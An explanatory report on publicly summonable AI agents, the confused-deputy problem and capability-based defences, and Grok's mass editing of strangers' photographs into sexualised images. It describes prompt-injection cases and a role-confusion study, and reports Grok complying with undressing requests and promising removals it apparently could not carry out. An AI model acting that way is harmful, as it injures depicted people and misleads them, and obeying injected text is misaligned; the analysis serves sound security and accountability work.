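# Publicly Summonable AI Agents and Other People's Content: Authority, Consent and Permissions

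## What publicly summonable agents are and whom they affect

A publicly summonable agent is an AI agent that people can start without any special relation to its operator or to the material it acts on. A mention, a reply or a new issue in a public code project is usually enough. The best-known example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A user who writes "@grok" under a post can get an answer in the same thread. In the summer of 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders posted pictures of a mother and her malnourished child in Gaza. A user asked Grok beneath the post what year the images were from, and Grok replied that they showed a hospital in Yemen in 2016. Reporters for *Fact check* (2025), a service of the German public broadcaster DW, traced the photograph to Gaza City on 23 July 2025. Meanwhile, other users were repeating the wrong answer under Sanders's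 post.

A private assistant works for one person, on that person's mail, files or calendar. It may well read other people's words, such as the emails they send, but only its user gives it instructions, and that user bears most of the consequences. Whether an assistant is private or publicly summonable depends on how a company deploys the model, and one company can offer both. Meta does so on Threads, its text-based social network. The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026) describes a private version, which every user can message directly, and a public account, @meta.ai, which people in five test countries can tag in the open feed.

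### The parties

The user who asked about the year is the invoker, the person or program whose message starts the agent. xAI is the operator, which runs the agent and gives it credentials, the accounts and keys that let it read and post. The content owner is whoever posted the material or holds rights in it. In the Sanders case, that could be Sanders, who posted the picture, or the Associated Press, which had distributed it. The mother and child are the depicted persons. Everyone else who sees the answer or is affected by it is a bystander, including the readers who believed Grok.

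These people may not know one another, and the harm may fall on someone other than the person who asked. A few days later, the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron posted a photograph of a starving nine-year-old girl in Gaza, taken by Omar Al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP. Users asked Grok where it came from. According to Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), Grok wrongly identified the girl as a named seven-year-old from Yemen, photographed in 2018, and Caron then faced accusations of spreading disinformation. Caron had not called on Grok, and neither had the photographer or either child. Grok eventually acknowledged the error but repeated it the next day.

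One person can fill several roles. Someone who tags an agent under their own selfie is the invoker, the content owner and the depicted person. This removes most of the difficulty, which returns if a stranger tags the agent instead.

### From a mention to an action

A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function the operator has made available (such as "delete topic") and specifies its inputs (such as which topic to delete). Ordinary software around the model holds the credentials, runs the function with them, and returns the result to the model.

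Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a CV containing a hidden instruction to the screening system to approve the candidate for interview. Developers can train a model to favour genuine instructions, or mark which text is data. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out that the underlying technology does not distinguish between data and instructions. The NCSC suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase refers to the "confused deputy", a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

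A summonable agent takes in text from strangers in two ways. The invoker's message is an instruction by design, and the surrounding thread, document or issue may contain other text that also works as an instruction. The scenes above required no prompt injection. The user under Sanders's post made the request openly and without deception, and X had built the product to take that kind of request.

### Where these agents appear

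Reply bots on social networks are the most exposed form, because almost anyone can invoke them on almost anything public. People who post have only blunt ways to keep the bots away from their posts. X says Grok will not surface posts from private accounts in answers to other people's queries, but making an account private means giving up a public audience. On Threads, users can mute Meta's public AI account but cannot block it. Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot* reported at the launch that people can also hide replies to their own posts when someone brings in the AI. But by then the agent has already read the post and answered.

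Forum bots give the site's administrator much finer control. Discourse, a widely used forum program, has separate switches for each agent covering private messages, mentions in public topics, direct chat and chat channels, according to its guide *AI bot*. Administrators can restrict an agent to certain groups of members and require a human to approve certain actions. They also choose its tools, which range from Search and Read to Edit Post, Move Posts and Delete Topic. The consequences of a mention can therefore range from trivial to serious, depending on the forum's settings. If the editing tools are on and every member can mention the agent, a newcomer's comment could lead it to change somebody else's post, unless a further check prevents it.

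Group chats have a smaller audience, but one member can still bring an agent into everyone's conversation. Any participant in a WhatsApp group can call Meta AI by name. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the exchange with the assistant then falls outside the end-to-end encryption that protects the rest of the chat, although everyone in the group can see it. Meta can access only messages that mention the assistant or that someone deliberately shares with it, according to a WhatsApp help page cited by Factly, an Indian fact-checking site. Viral posts claiming that Meta AI reads whole groups are therefore wrong. A setting called Advanced Chat Privacy disables some of the AI features. It is off by default, and by default any member can switch it on or off for everyone.

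OpenAI announced in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) that ChatGPT could use members' profile photographs when someone asked for a personalised image. One member could therefore request an image that used another member's face, though members had at least accepted an invitation to join the chat. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, the company began winding down the product on 9 July 2026. OpenAI still offers agents for the office messaging service Slack. Once someone has mentioned one of these agents, it can also respond to relevant follow-up messages in the thread, so a colleague who never called the agent may trigger a response.

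Coding agents work in repositories, the shared folders that hold a software project's code. Some projects start an agent automatically whenever someone opens an issue, which is a public bug report or request for a change. If anyone can open an issue, a stranger's bug report can start an agent that runs with the project's own credentials.

Support bots are the most familiar kind. A shop or an airline puts one on its website or messaging account, and any visitor can start it. WhatsApp markets a business AI that answers common questions, explains return policies and recommends products. The business decides which topics, chats and contacts the AI handles. Most visitors ask about their own purchase, so a support bot resembles a private assistant until it can look up or change records, which belong to the business and its other customers.

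### How people use Grok in public

Almost all the measurements of these agents concern Grok. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analyses a random sample of 169,137 pairs of a user's prompt and Grok's reply, posted between 7 March and 28 May 2025. Users wrote 79.8% of the prompts as replies in existing threads. A language model classified 54.4% of the prompts as requests for context or verification, such as where a surname comes from, what film a clip belongs to, or whether a claim is true. It classified another 12.5% as attempts to argue a point and 9.9% as jokes. The model's labels matched those of two human assistants reasonably well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.767 (1 would be perfect), so the percentages are approximate.

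A later sample shows a similar pattern. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 interactions between August and November 2025 and found that only 6.4% of the calls opened a new thread. They classed 21.7% of interactions as fact-checking, compared with 17.8% in the earlier sample. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot from Perplexity, or 7.6% of all interactions. These shares probably differ mostly because the studies used different definitions.

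Between 80% and 94% of calls to Grok arrive beneath an existing post, so a call is usually a request about words or pictures that someone else put there. The match is not exact, because some callers are continuing an argument with Grok itself or asking under their own post, and some calls that open a thread quote somebody else.

The largest of the public collections, *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,098,394 posts in 182,707 threads, written by 241,386 users between March and early October 2025. Earlier collections of conversations with language models mostly record one person talking to one model, whereas these threads often contain several people, many of whom are arguing and call on Grok to settle the dispute. In one thread, a user posted condolences for deaths caused by heavy rain in Nepal. A second user told Grok to translate the message in the voice of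 the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words added, and Grok did so in the same thread.

An automatic filter flagged 366 of Grok's replies in that collection (0.09%) as toxic. Migliarini and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. The filter also scores wording, so it can miss polite replies that harm someone, such as Grok's reply about the Sanders photographs.

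Most people who call Grok are established users of the platform rather than throwaway accounts. Bobek and colleagues found that more than three quarters of callers had posted at least 1,000 times, and more than three quarters had accounts at least 1.6 years old. They also found that 76.8% of users called Grok only once, and concluded that adoption is wide but shallow. That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. Mei and colleagues later counted an average of about 23,000 posts an hour mentioning Grok, and a person who calls Grok every week will usually appear only once in a thin sample of traffic on anything like that scale.

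Few people see a typical answer. The median reply in the *Asking Grok* sample received 44 impressions, and half the replies that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. The posts at the top of those threads had a median of 39,304 views. The replies averaged 147 views, about seven times their median, so a small number were viewed far more than the rest. The mistaken answers about Gaza also spread widely, partly because users copied them by hand.

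Even small percentages can amount to many requests because people call Grok so often. In the last seven days of August 2025, users wrote more than 7.1 million posts calling Grok, though that week included a jump in use that may have come from a marketing video. Over the three months, Grok answered about 62% of calls, or some 13,000 an hour. Harassment made up 0.4% of prompts in the spring sample. If that share held in the autumn, Grok would have answered more than a thousand harassment requests a day.

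The categories classify requests by what the invoker wanted and don't cover what the request meant for anyone else. Bobek and colleagues give "Who is in this picture?" as an example of an information request, the largest and most innocuous-looking group, but for the person in the picture it may be the most consequential question in the thread. Mei and colleagues saw users ask Grok, often under adult content, whether a person in a post had other social media accounts. Users were already asking for altered pictures in the spring of 2025, with requests ranging from turning a photograph into a cartoon to making the person in it "bald and obese". All of these samples end before the wave of sexualised image edits at the turn of 2026, and in the autumn sample only 0.1% of Grok's posts carried an image or video.

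## The confused deputy problem and the capability answer

A publicly summonable agent often has rights that the person calling it lacks. For example, a forum bot may have editing tools that the newcomer mentioning it does not. Ordinary programs were in this position decades before language models, and the phrase "confused deputy" comes from an accident with a compiler in the 1970s.

### Hardy's compiler

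In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and, if they wanted debugging output, name a file for it.

The staff had also set up the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. The compiler wrote these to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information.

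One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

Hardy could not find a file name check that worked, although adding one to the compiler is an obvious repair. Refusing every name outside the customer's own directory would block people with good reason to send output elsewhere. Refusing names in SYSX would block people with legitimate access who might want output there, and SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

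Hardy points out that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the staff added the licence, and they could have noticed only by checking every case where the compiler wrote a file. Changing the operating system's general rules did not help much either, because each new permission opened holes in previously secure programs and each new restriction broke programs that people were using properly. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

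Tymshare then added a "switch hats" system call that let the compiler choose between its licence and the customer's rights for a particular request. If it used the customer's rights to open the debugging file, a request for BILL would fail, as it should. This fixed the real fault, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the call.

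He argues that the problem arises because the compiler "serves two masters". It needs authority from the licence to write statistics and authority from the customer who runs it to write debugging output, but an ordinary request to open a file has no place to state which authority applies.

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and for nothing else in SYSX. The customer would hand over a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. A customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for that file, and so could not mount the attack.

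Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, translate this into Unix terms. A small launcher program with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that identifies an open file. The compiler writes to that descriptor and never handles the file's name.

Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage, but he reports that capability systems were usually smaller than systems built on access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. He was not a neutral judge, since he worked for Key Logic, which built a capability system called KeyKOS.

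### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the story to four conditions. A privilege is a pair (o, r), where o is an operation, such as writing, and r is a resource, such as a file. Priv(X) is the set of privileges that a party X holds. A confused deputy occurs when, for some user U and deputy D:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
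3. U sends D a request;
4. D performs o on r as a consequence of that request.

At Tymshare, the operation o was writing and the resource r was the file BILL. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses almost the same conditions for AI agents. In its example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it performs administrative tasks there. If the agent shows the salaries, it is a confused deputy.

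Taken literally, Gallo's conditions are too broad. Whenever a customer ran the Tymshare compiler, it also wrote to STAT, which the customer presumably had no right to do. Those writes meet all four conditions, even though the staff had set the compiler up to make them. The same is true of any bot that replies from its own account, since the person who called it has no right to post from there.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) attributes the fault to the purpose for which the compiler used its authority. Purpose is hard to formalize, and *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) comes closest to doing so. Under its definition, a program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every resource an attacker would like to change, either nothing the attacker does affects what ends up there, or the attacker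 could have written the same thing directly.

A compiler that charges by the size of the source file would still fail that test, because every program a customer submits influences the billing file. Rajani and colleagues therefore let the designer exempt certain steps from the test by "endorsing" them. Someone has to decide which kinds of influence by strangers are acceptable, because that can't be derived from the definition.

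### Lists and capabilities

Computer scientists often set out who may do what in an access matrix, a table that Butler Lampson described in 1971. It has a row for each party and a column for each resource. For the Tymshare accident it would look like this:

| | Customer's own file | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none |
| Compiler, when the customer runs it | write | write | write |

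An access control list is one column of this table, kept with the resource. The list for BILL shows that the compiler may write to it. In the simplest account of capabilities, each party instead keeps its own row. Both arrangements record the same cells, so many people have concluded that they are equivalent.

Miller and colleagues call this the "Equivalence Myth". The table records rights at one moment, but not how programs refer to resources or how rights are transferred. Access control lists and capabilities differ in both respects.

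In an access-list system, a program refers to a resource by name, and the system checks whether the program has the right to use it. Anyone can pass on a name, even without any right to the resource. At Tymshare, the customer chose the file, and the compiler's licence supplied the right to write to it. A capability is a reference that carries the right with it, so choosing the file also supplies the right to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority", and no access-list system can have it.

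Miller and colleagues also ask whether a program has to select the authority it uses. Authority is ambient if it applies automatically whenever the program acts. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it gives the file's name but presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. They compare this to a door that opens by itself for anyone allowed through.

Removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable but not impossible. If the compiler held one key for billing and received another from the customer for debugging output, it would be safe as long as it used each key only for its own purpose. If it instead tried every key until the file opened, the customer could fool it as before. A system that follows the rule "no designation without authority" avoids this problem, because the reference that identifies the file also determines which permission is used.

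Access lists and capability systems also differ in what they treat as a party. Lists usually name accounts, because administrators have to keep the lists up to date and accounts change slowly. A summonable agent that answers thousands of strangers from one account is therefore a single party on such a list, whoever called it. Capability systems can treat each running copy of a program as a separate party with its own rights.

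Rajani and colleagues later proved part of this argument. They wrote a small programming language and gave it two sets of rules, one based on access lists and one on capabilities that cannot designate without authority. The list rules allow every program run that the capability rules allow, as well as others, including the attack on the compiler.

### Passing a right on and taking it back

Critics of capabilities have long argued that holders can pass them on without limit and that nobody can take them back. Miller and colleagues reply that both complaints treat a capability like a metal key, which its owner can copy for anyone. In existing capability systems, a program can send messages only to parties for which it holds a capability. If Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol, she needs capabilities for both Carol and Bob. Bob cannot receive any rights from a group of programs if no chain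 of capabilities leads from the group to him.

W. E. Boebert made the best-known objection to capabilities in 1984. In his example, Alice works at a low level of secrecy and Bob at a high one. Bob may read low-level files but must not write to them, because he could leak secrets. Alice has a capability to write to a low-level file, and she stores it in that file. When Bob reads the file, he gets the capability and can copy secrets into the file.

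Boebert's attack works only if programs can read and write capabilities as ordinary data. Most capability operating systems keep capabilities separate from data, so Bob could have read Alice's words but not obtained her right. In systems where a capability is just a string of characters, like a password, the attack works unless the designers take further precautions.

A revocable forwarder addresses the complaint about withdrawal. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have access to Carol for a limited time. She creates two linked objects, F and R, and gives Bob a capability for F, keeping R and her own capability for Carol to herself. Messages Bob sends to F pass through R to Carol, so he can use F as if it were Carol.

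To end the arrangement, Alice instructs R to stop forwarding, and R drops its reference to Carol. Bob still holds his capability for F, but F no longer reaches Carol. If Bob has given F to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment, even if Alice does not know that Ted exists. The computer scientist David Redell described this method in 1974. A forwarder cannot recover what Bob has already copied. Alice could also build a forwarder that passes on read requests and drops write requests. Bob would then have a weaker right than hers, a restriction that security researchers call attenuation.

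### When more than two parties take part

Most of these examples involve a user and a program. Tyler Close argued in *ACLs Don't* (2009), an HP Laboratories report, that access control lists cannot make correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two principals. A principal is a party in whose name someone can request or authorise an action. The decision depends on information that is lost as messages pass from one principal to the next.

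One of his examples is cross-site request forgery, which Adam Barth (2010) defines as an attack that injects network requests through the user's browser. Suppose a user has logged in to a webmail site. The site has given the browser a cookie, a piece of data that identifies the account, and the browser attaches it to every request it sends there. The user then opens an attacker's page, where a form makes the browser send the webmail site a request to delete all the user's mail. The browser attaches the cookie, and the site deletes the mail because the account has permission to do so.

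The webmail site checked the right account, but nothing in the request showed that the attacker had composed it. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an article from Close's project on capability security for the web, likens the browser to Hardy's compiler. The browser acts for both its user and the pages the user visits, and it cannot mark which of them a request came from.

The most popular defence is to put an unguessable secret into the site's own forms. The attacker does not know the secret, so their page cannot produce a request that the site will accept. According to Waterken, the secret is a form of explicit authority. Web developers have therefore patched the failure of access lists by using something close to a capability.

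Close (2009) gave a more elaborate case on a mailing list for web standards. To print a picture, a photo site asks a printing site for a new job. The printing site creates an empty file at a storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and sends back the file's address. The photo site then asks the storage service to copy the picture to that address. But suppose the printing site instead sends back the address of a different picture that the photo site already owns. The storage service then receives a request from the photo site to overwrite one of the photo site's own files, and it complies.

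Ian Hickson, arguing with Close on the mailing list, replied that the photo site had trusted hostile input. Close asked what check it should have made. The photo site could have compared the address with a list of its own pictures, but this is the kind of name check that failed at Tymshare. It works only while that list contains every file the site can write to but outsiders should not choose. With capabilities, the printing site would have had to hand over a right to overwrite the picture, a right it did not have. Miller made a similar criticism of a proposed fix for request forgery on the same mailing list, writing that it only postponed the problem by one level.

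In the university lecture *Object Capabilities*, Gernot Heiser (2025) calls the confused deputy an inherent problem of access lists. That is true of lists that identify only the immediate sender of a request. But a system can also keep the lists and send the missing information with the request.

### Recording who speaks for whom

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues worked out how to do this at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). Their central idea is a "speaks for" relation between principals. A speaks for B if, whenever A says something, others may believe that B says it too. For example, an encryption key may speak for a person, and the person may speak for a research group. If a file's access list names the group, the system grants a request made with that person's key.

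New links come from a rule called handoff, which in its basic form is:

(A says (B ⇒ A)) ⊃ (B ⇒ A)

The double arrow means "speaks for" and the horseshoe means "implies". In words, B speaks for A if A says so. Nobody can get the right to speak for A without a statement from A or from someone who already speaks for A.

Plain "speaks for" delegates all of a person's authority, which is usually too much. Lampson and colleagues add roles, so that a person can act "as manager" for some tasks and with fewer rights for others. They also add a compound principal written "B for A", meaning B acting on A's behalf. A must issue a statement delegating to B, and B must issue one accepting. Both must consent because both contribute to whatever "B for A" says. The delegation lasts perhaps 30 minutes, after which B must ask A to renew it.

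At Tymshare, the compiler could have asked to open the debugging file as "compiler for customer". The access list for BILL would have had no such entry, so the request would have failed. This gives Hardy's call a separate identity for each customer, which removes one of his complaints about it. But the compiler still has to choose the right identity. If it asked for a file in its own name by mistake, the request would succeed whenever the compiler itself had permission.

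Access control lists have an advantage when strangers can start an agent, because they depend on identifying who makes each request. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that lists appeal to administrators because they can list parties whose identities they know. A request from "agent for invoker" identifies both the person who asked and the program that acted. A capability need not identify anyone, since holding it is enough. Someone whose photograph or post an agent has altered will want to know who asked for the change, so a system built on capabilities would need to record this separately.

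Much of the scheme depends on one principal quoting another. Lampson and colleagues warn that A quoting B does not prove that B said it, because A could be mistaken or lying. Such a mistake would have been a bug in the programs they had in mind, but language models make such mistakes routinely.

### When the deputy is a language model

Hardy's compiler received the name of the debugging file and the source code separately, and its programmers had fixed what each was for, so it never mixed them up. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the invoker's message and the surrounding thread as one stream of text.

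The markers that developers put around the parts of a prompt are weaker than they look. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking. It found that models judge this largely by the style of the text, which usually outweighs the marker when the two conflict. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the model's internal state showed the least confusion about the speaker and 70% where it showed the most.

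A deputy of this kind can misidentify who is asking and present a bystander's comment as the invoker's request. Ordinary software can limit such errors in the record, because the platform can identify the account that wrote the mention and log it without relying on the model. It is much harder to establish which words in the thread led the model to make a particular tool call.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC article that is the source of the phrase "inherently confusable deputy", David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command separately from the form's contents, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. David C concludes that developers can repair a classical confused deputy,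 but with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the consequences.

Capabilities are well suited to limiting the consequences when a model is deceived. Suppose a newcomer mentions a forum bot, and the mention gives the bot a capability to edit the newcomer's own posts and nothing more. Another member has written in the thread that the bot should delete the whole topic. The model may be fooled into writing a tool call to delete it, but the call will fail because the bot has no capability for the topic. This protection does not depend on the model's understanding. The bot might still make a foolish edit to the newcomer's posts, since the capability allows that.

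The protection depends on how the operator handles the capabilities. If the software shows the model a secret link that carries a right, the capability becomes a string in the model's text, as it was when Boebert's attack worked. A stranger might persuade the model to repeat the link in a public reply, and everyone who read the reply would gain the right. The software around the model therefore has to hold the capability and give the model only a harmless label for it.

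The agent also must not save a capability from one request and use it in another. According to Gallo, capabilities rule out the confused deputy within a single step, but the problem returns if a program keeps a capability and uses it outside the request it came with. For longer chains, he proposes that each step pass on only rights it received (Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the set of rights at step i). The last agent or service then cannot use a right that was missing at the start, however long the chain is. Several recent agent designs tie capabilities to requests in a similar way.

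Language models undermine one part of Hardy's remedy, the matching of each right to its purpose. His compiler would have held two capabilities, and fixed code would have used one to write the statistics file and the other to write the debugging file. A language model that holds one capability from the invoker and another from the operator chooses between them by reading text, some of which a stranger may have written.

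Capabilities also do little to control what an agent writes where it is allowed to write. Rajani and colleagues showed that, in ordinary programs, capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker supplies the target, as the Tymshare customer did, but not attacks in which the deputy already has access to the target and the attacker influences what goes into it. This second kind of attack can happen when a web server copies a visitor's text into a protected database. A public reply bot is always exposed to it, because the bot has the right to post from its own account and strangers shape what it posts. Grok needed only that right to post its wrong answers about the photographs from Gaza.

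Rajani and colleagues offer a stronger remedy, provenance tracking, which labels each value with the least trusted party that influenced it and blocks low-trust values from being written to protected resources. In their small language, tracking every influence stops all confused deputy attacks. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a capability design for AI agents, treats such labels as a complement to capabilities, since labels restrict where data may go and capabilities restrict who may use which right.

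Any word a language model has read may influence anything it writes, so strict tracking would give all its output the trust level of the least trusted person in the thread. David C recommends a similar rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. The rule came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. On a public thread, where anyone can comment, an agent following this rule could do only what any stranger was already allowed to do.

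## Grok and the editing of other people's photographs

On 25 December 2025, Elon Musk invited X's users to try a new feature that let anyone alter any picture on the site. In the video he shared, a user hovers over a photograph of a couple, opens "Edit image" and types a request, and Grok adds two children. On a phone, users could open the same tool by pressing and holding a picture. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that posters had no way to opt out. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), X did not ask posters for permission or tell them about the edits. Some artists said they would stop uploading work and leave the site.

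Users could also request an edit by tagging @grok under a photograph, and Grok replied with the altered picture. Anyone with a copy of the picture could instead use the separate Grok app or website. X's later restrictions mostly covered requests made by tagging @grok and left the other methods at least partly available.

### The surge at New Year

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph just before midnight on New Year's Eve that her fiancé had taken of her in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She told Reuters that she assumed the bot would refuse (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*, 2026). Soon nearly naked pictures of her were circulating on X. When she protested there, more users asked Grok for more explicit versions.

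On Friday 2 January, Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, most of them aimed at young women. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, so a little over a quarter of the attempts at least partly succeeded. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so a later count would have missed them.

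A 23-year-old student who gave her name as Maddie posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another then asked for something more revealing. She and her friends reported the images to X but got no response, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. A costume performer called Mikomi posted a notice that she did not consent to Grok altering her photographs and blocked its account, but found that neither made any difference.

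Other women argued with Grok in the replies. It often apologised and said it would remove the pictures, but in many cases they stayed up. A language model can say it will remove a picture even if it has no tool for doing so.

The requests were already arriving in late December, but interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Several organisations, including the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, had warned xAI months earlier, in 2025, that its image generator could easily become a tool for undressing people.

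### How many images

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The data came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and the totals include harmless pictures.

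The Times, the British nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the researcher Genevieve Oh and the research group AI Forensics each estimated what share of the images was sexual. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the CCDH's findings, and Bloomberg's figures come from Oh. AI Forensics published its estimate in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

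| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December–8 January | Photorealistic people in sexual poses or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | 65% | About 3 million in 11 days |
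| Genevieve Oh | Posts by @Grok over 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% of Grok's images overall | 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, published 5 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters then checked a selection by hand. The CCDH also used an AI tool, which classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows how the group applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images.

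Much of the spread in the percentages comes from differing definitions. The Times counted only women, whereas the CCDH counted everyone. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so images of women in minimal attire made up roughly 43% of the total, close to the Times's figure.

Oh's figure of 85% for the share of Grok's images that were sexualised is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If it applies to the day on which she counted 6,700 sexualised images an hour, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total, while the Times's count averages more than 20,000. Either that day was unusually quiet or Oh's collection missed many images. If it missed mostly harmless ones, 85% is too high. Her hourly figure is plausible, since the Times's estimate comes to about 8,300 sexualised images of women an hour.

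The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. On 15 January, 29% of those 101 images were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, the image often remained available to anyone with its direct URL.

None of these figures is a count of victims. The CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its 3 million includes pictures of people who never existed as well as edits of real photographs. One person could also appear in many images, as Yukari did.

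### Four steps in one

People had been making such images for years with dedicated software. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, divides the older process into four steps. Someone had to get a tool, usually a special app or website, find and upload a picture of the target, generate the fake in private, and publish it somewhere else. Each step took effort, and there was a gap between making the image and distributing it.

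On X, a user could have someone else's photograph edited and published with a single reply. The tool was part of the platform, and the photograph was already in the thread or attached to the request. Grok answered with a public post, so generating the image also distributed it. The person asking never had to handle the edited file, and the result appeared beneath the original, where the target's followers could find it. Grok published it from its own account, which raises the question of whose authority it was using.

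Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At the rate the Times estimated, Grok posted that many sexualised images of women in a little over five hours. This overstates the difference, because videos take more work than stills. Oh made a closer comparison, finding that Grok produced 6,700 images an hour while the other leading sites for such material averaged 79.

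The four steps become a single step only when someone tags @grok. A person who uses the Grok app in private still has to publish the result separately. Blocking image requests to @grok therefore makes publishing a separate step again, but people can still make the picture in the app.

### The January restrictions

X's first response, on 8 January (9 January in some accounts), was to limit image generation by the @grok account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. But The Verge tested free accounts and found that the "Edit image" button on X's desktop site and the long press in its app still worked, according to *Elon Musk’s X Partially Restricts Grok’s Image Editing Amid Deepfake Controversy*. The Grok app and website also remained free to use.

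Requiring a subscription makes abuse more expensive and may make the user who invokes Grok easier to trace, but it does not establish whether the person in the photograph has consented.

On 14 January, X announced that the @grok account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked such edits to photographs worldwide, but blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal. X also said that only subscribers could now create or edit images through the account. Molla reported in *X says it's stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis* being able to edit an image without a subscription after the announcement. Two days later, The Guardian found that some requests still produced fake nudes.

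Conger and colleagues found that after the restrictions, Grok largely ignored requests to show women in bikinis but still showed them in other close-fitting clothes. The restrictions did not apply to the Grok app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

### What remained in February and March

Fontana and colleagues studied public use of Grok after these changes. In late 2025 they had asked X for data under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that gives researchers a way to study large platforms. X declined, so they set up ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times each day and saved the latest conversations, usually about twenty at a time. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules.

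The researchers collected 2,039,067 conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, or 2.5%. The researchers could no longer retrieve the images in 1,436 of these, possibly because X or the users had deleted them, which left 50,041 conversations to analyse.

The researchers used Qwen3.5, an AI model that can process both text and images, to check whether the user in each conversation had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. To check compliance, the model compared the original picture with the result. It flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. One annotator then reviewed all of these by hand and confirmed 1,526. The researchers used only one annotator to limit how many people had to look at the material.

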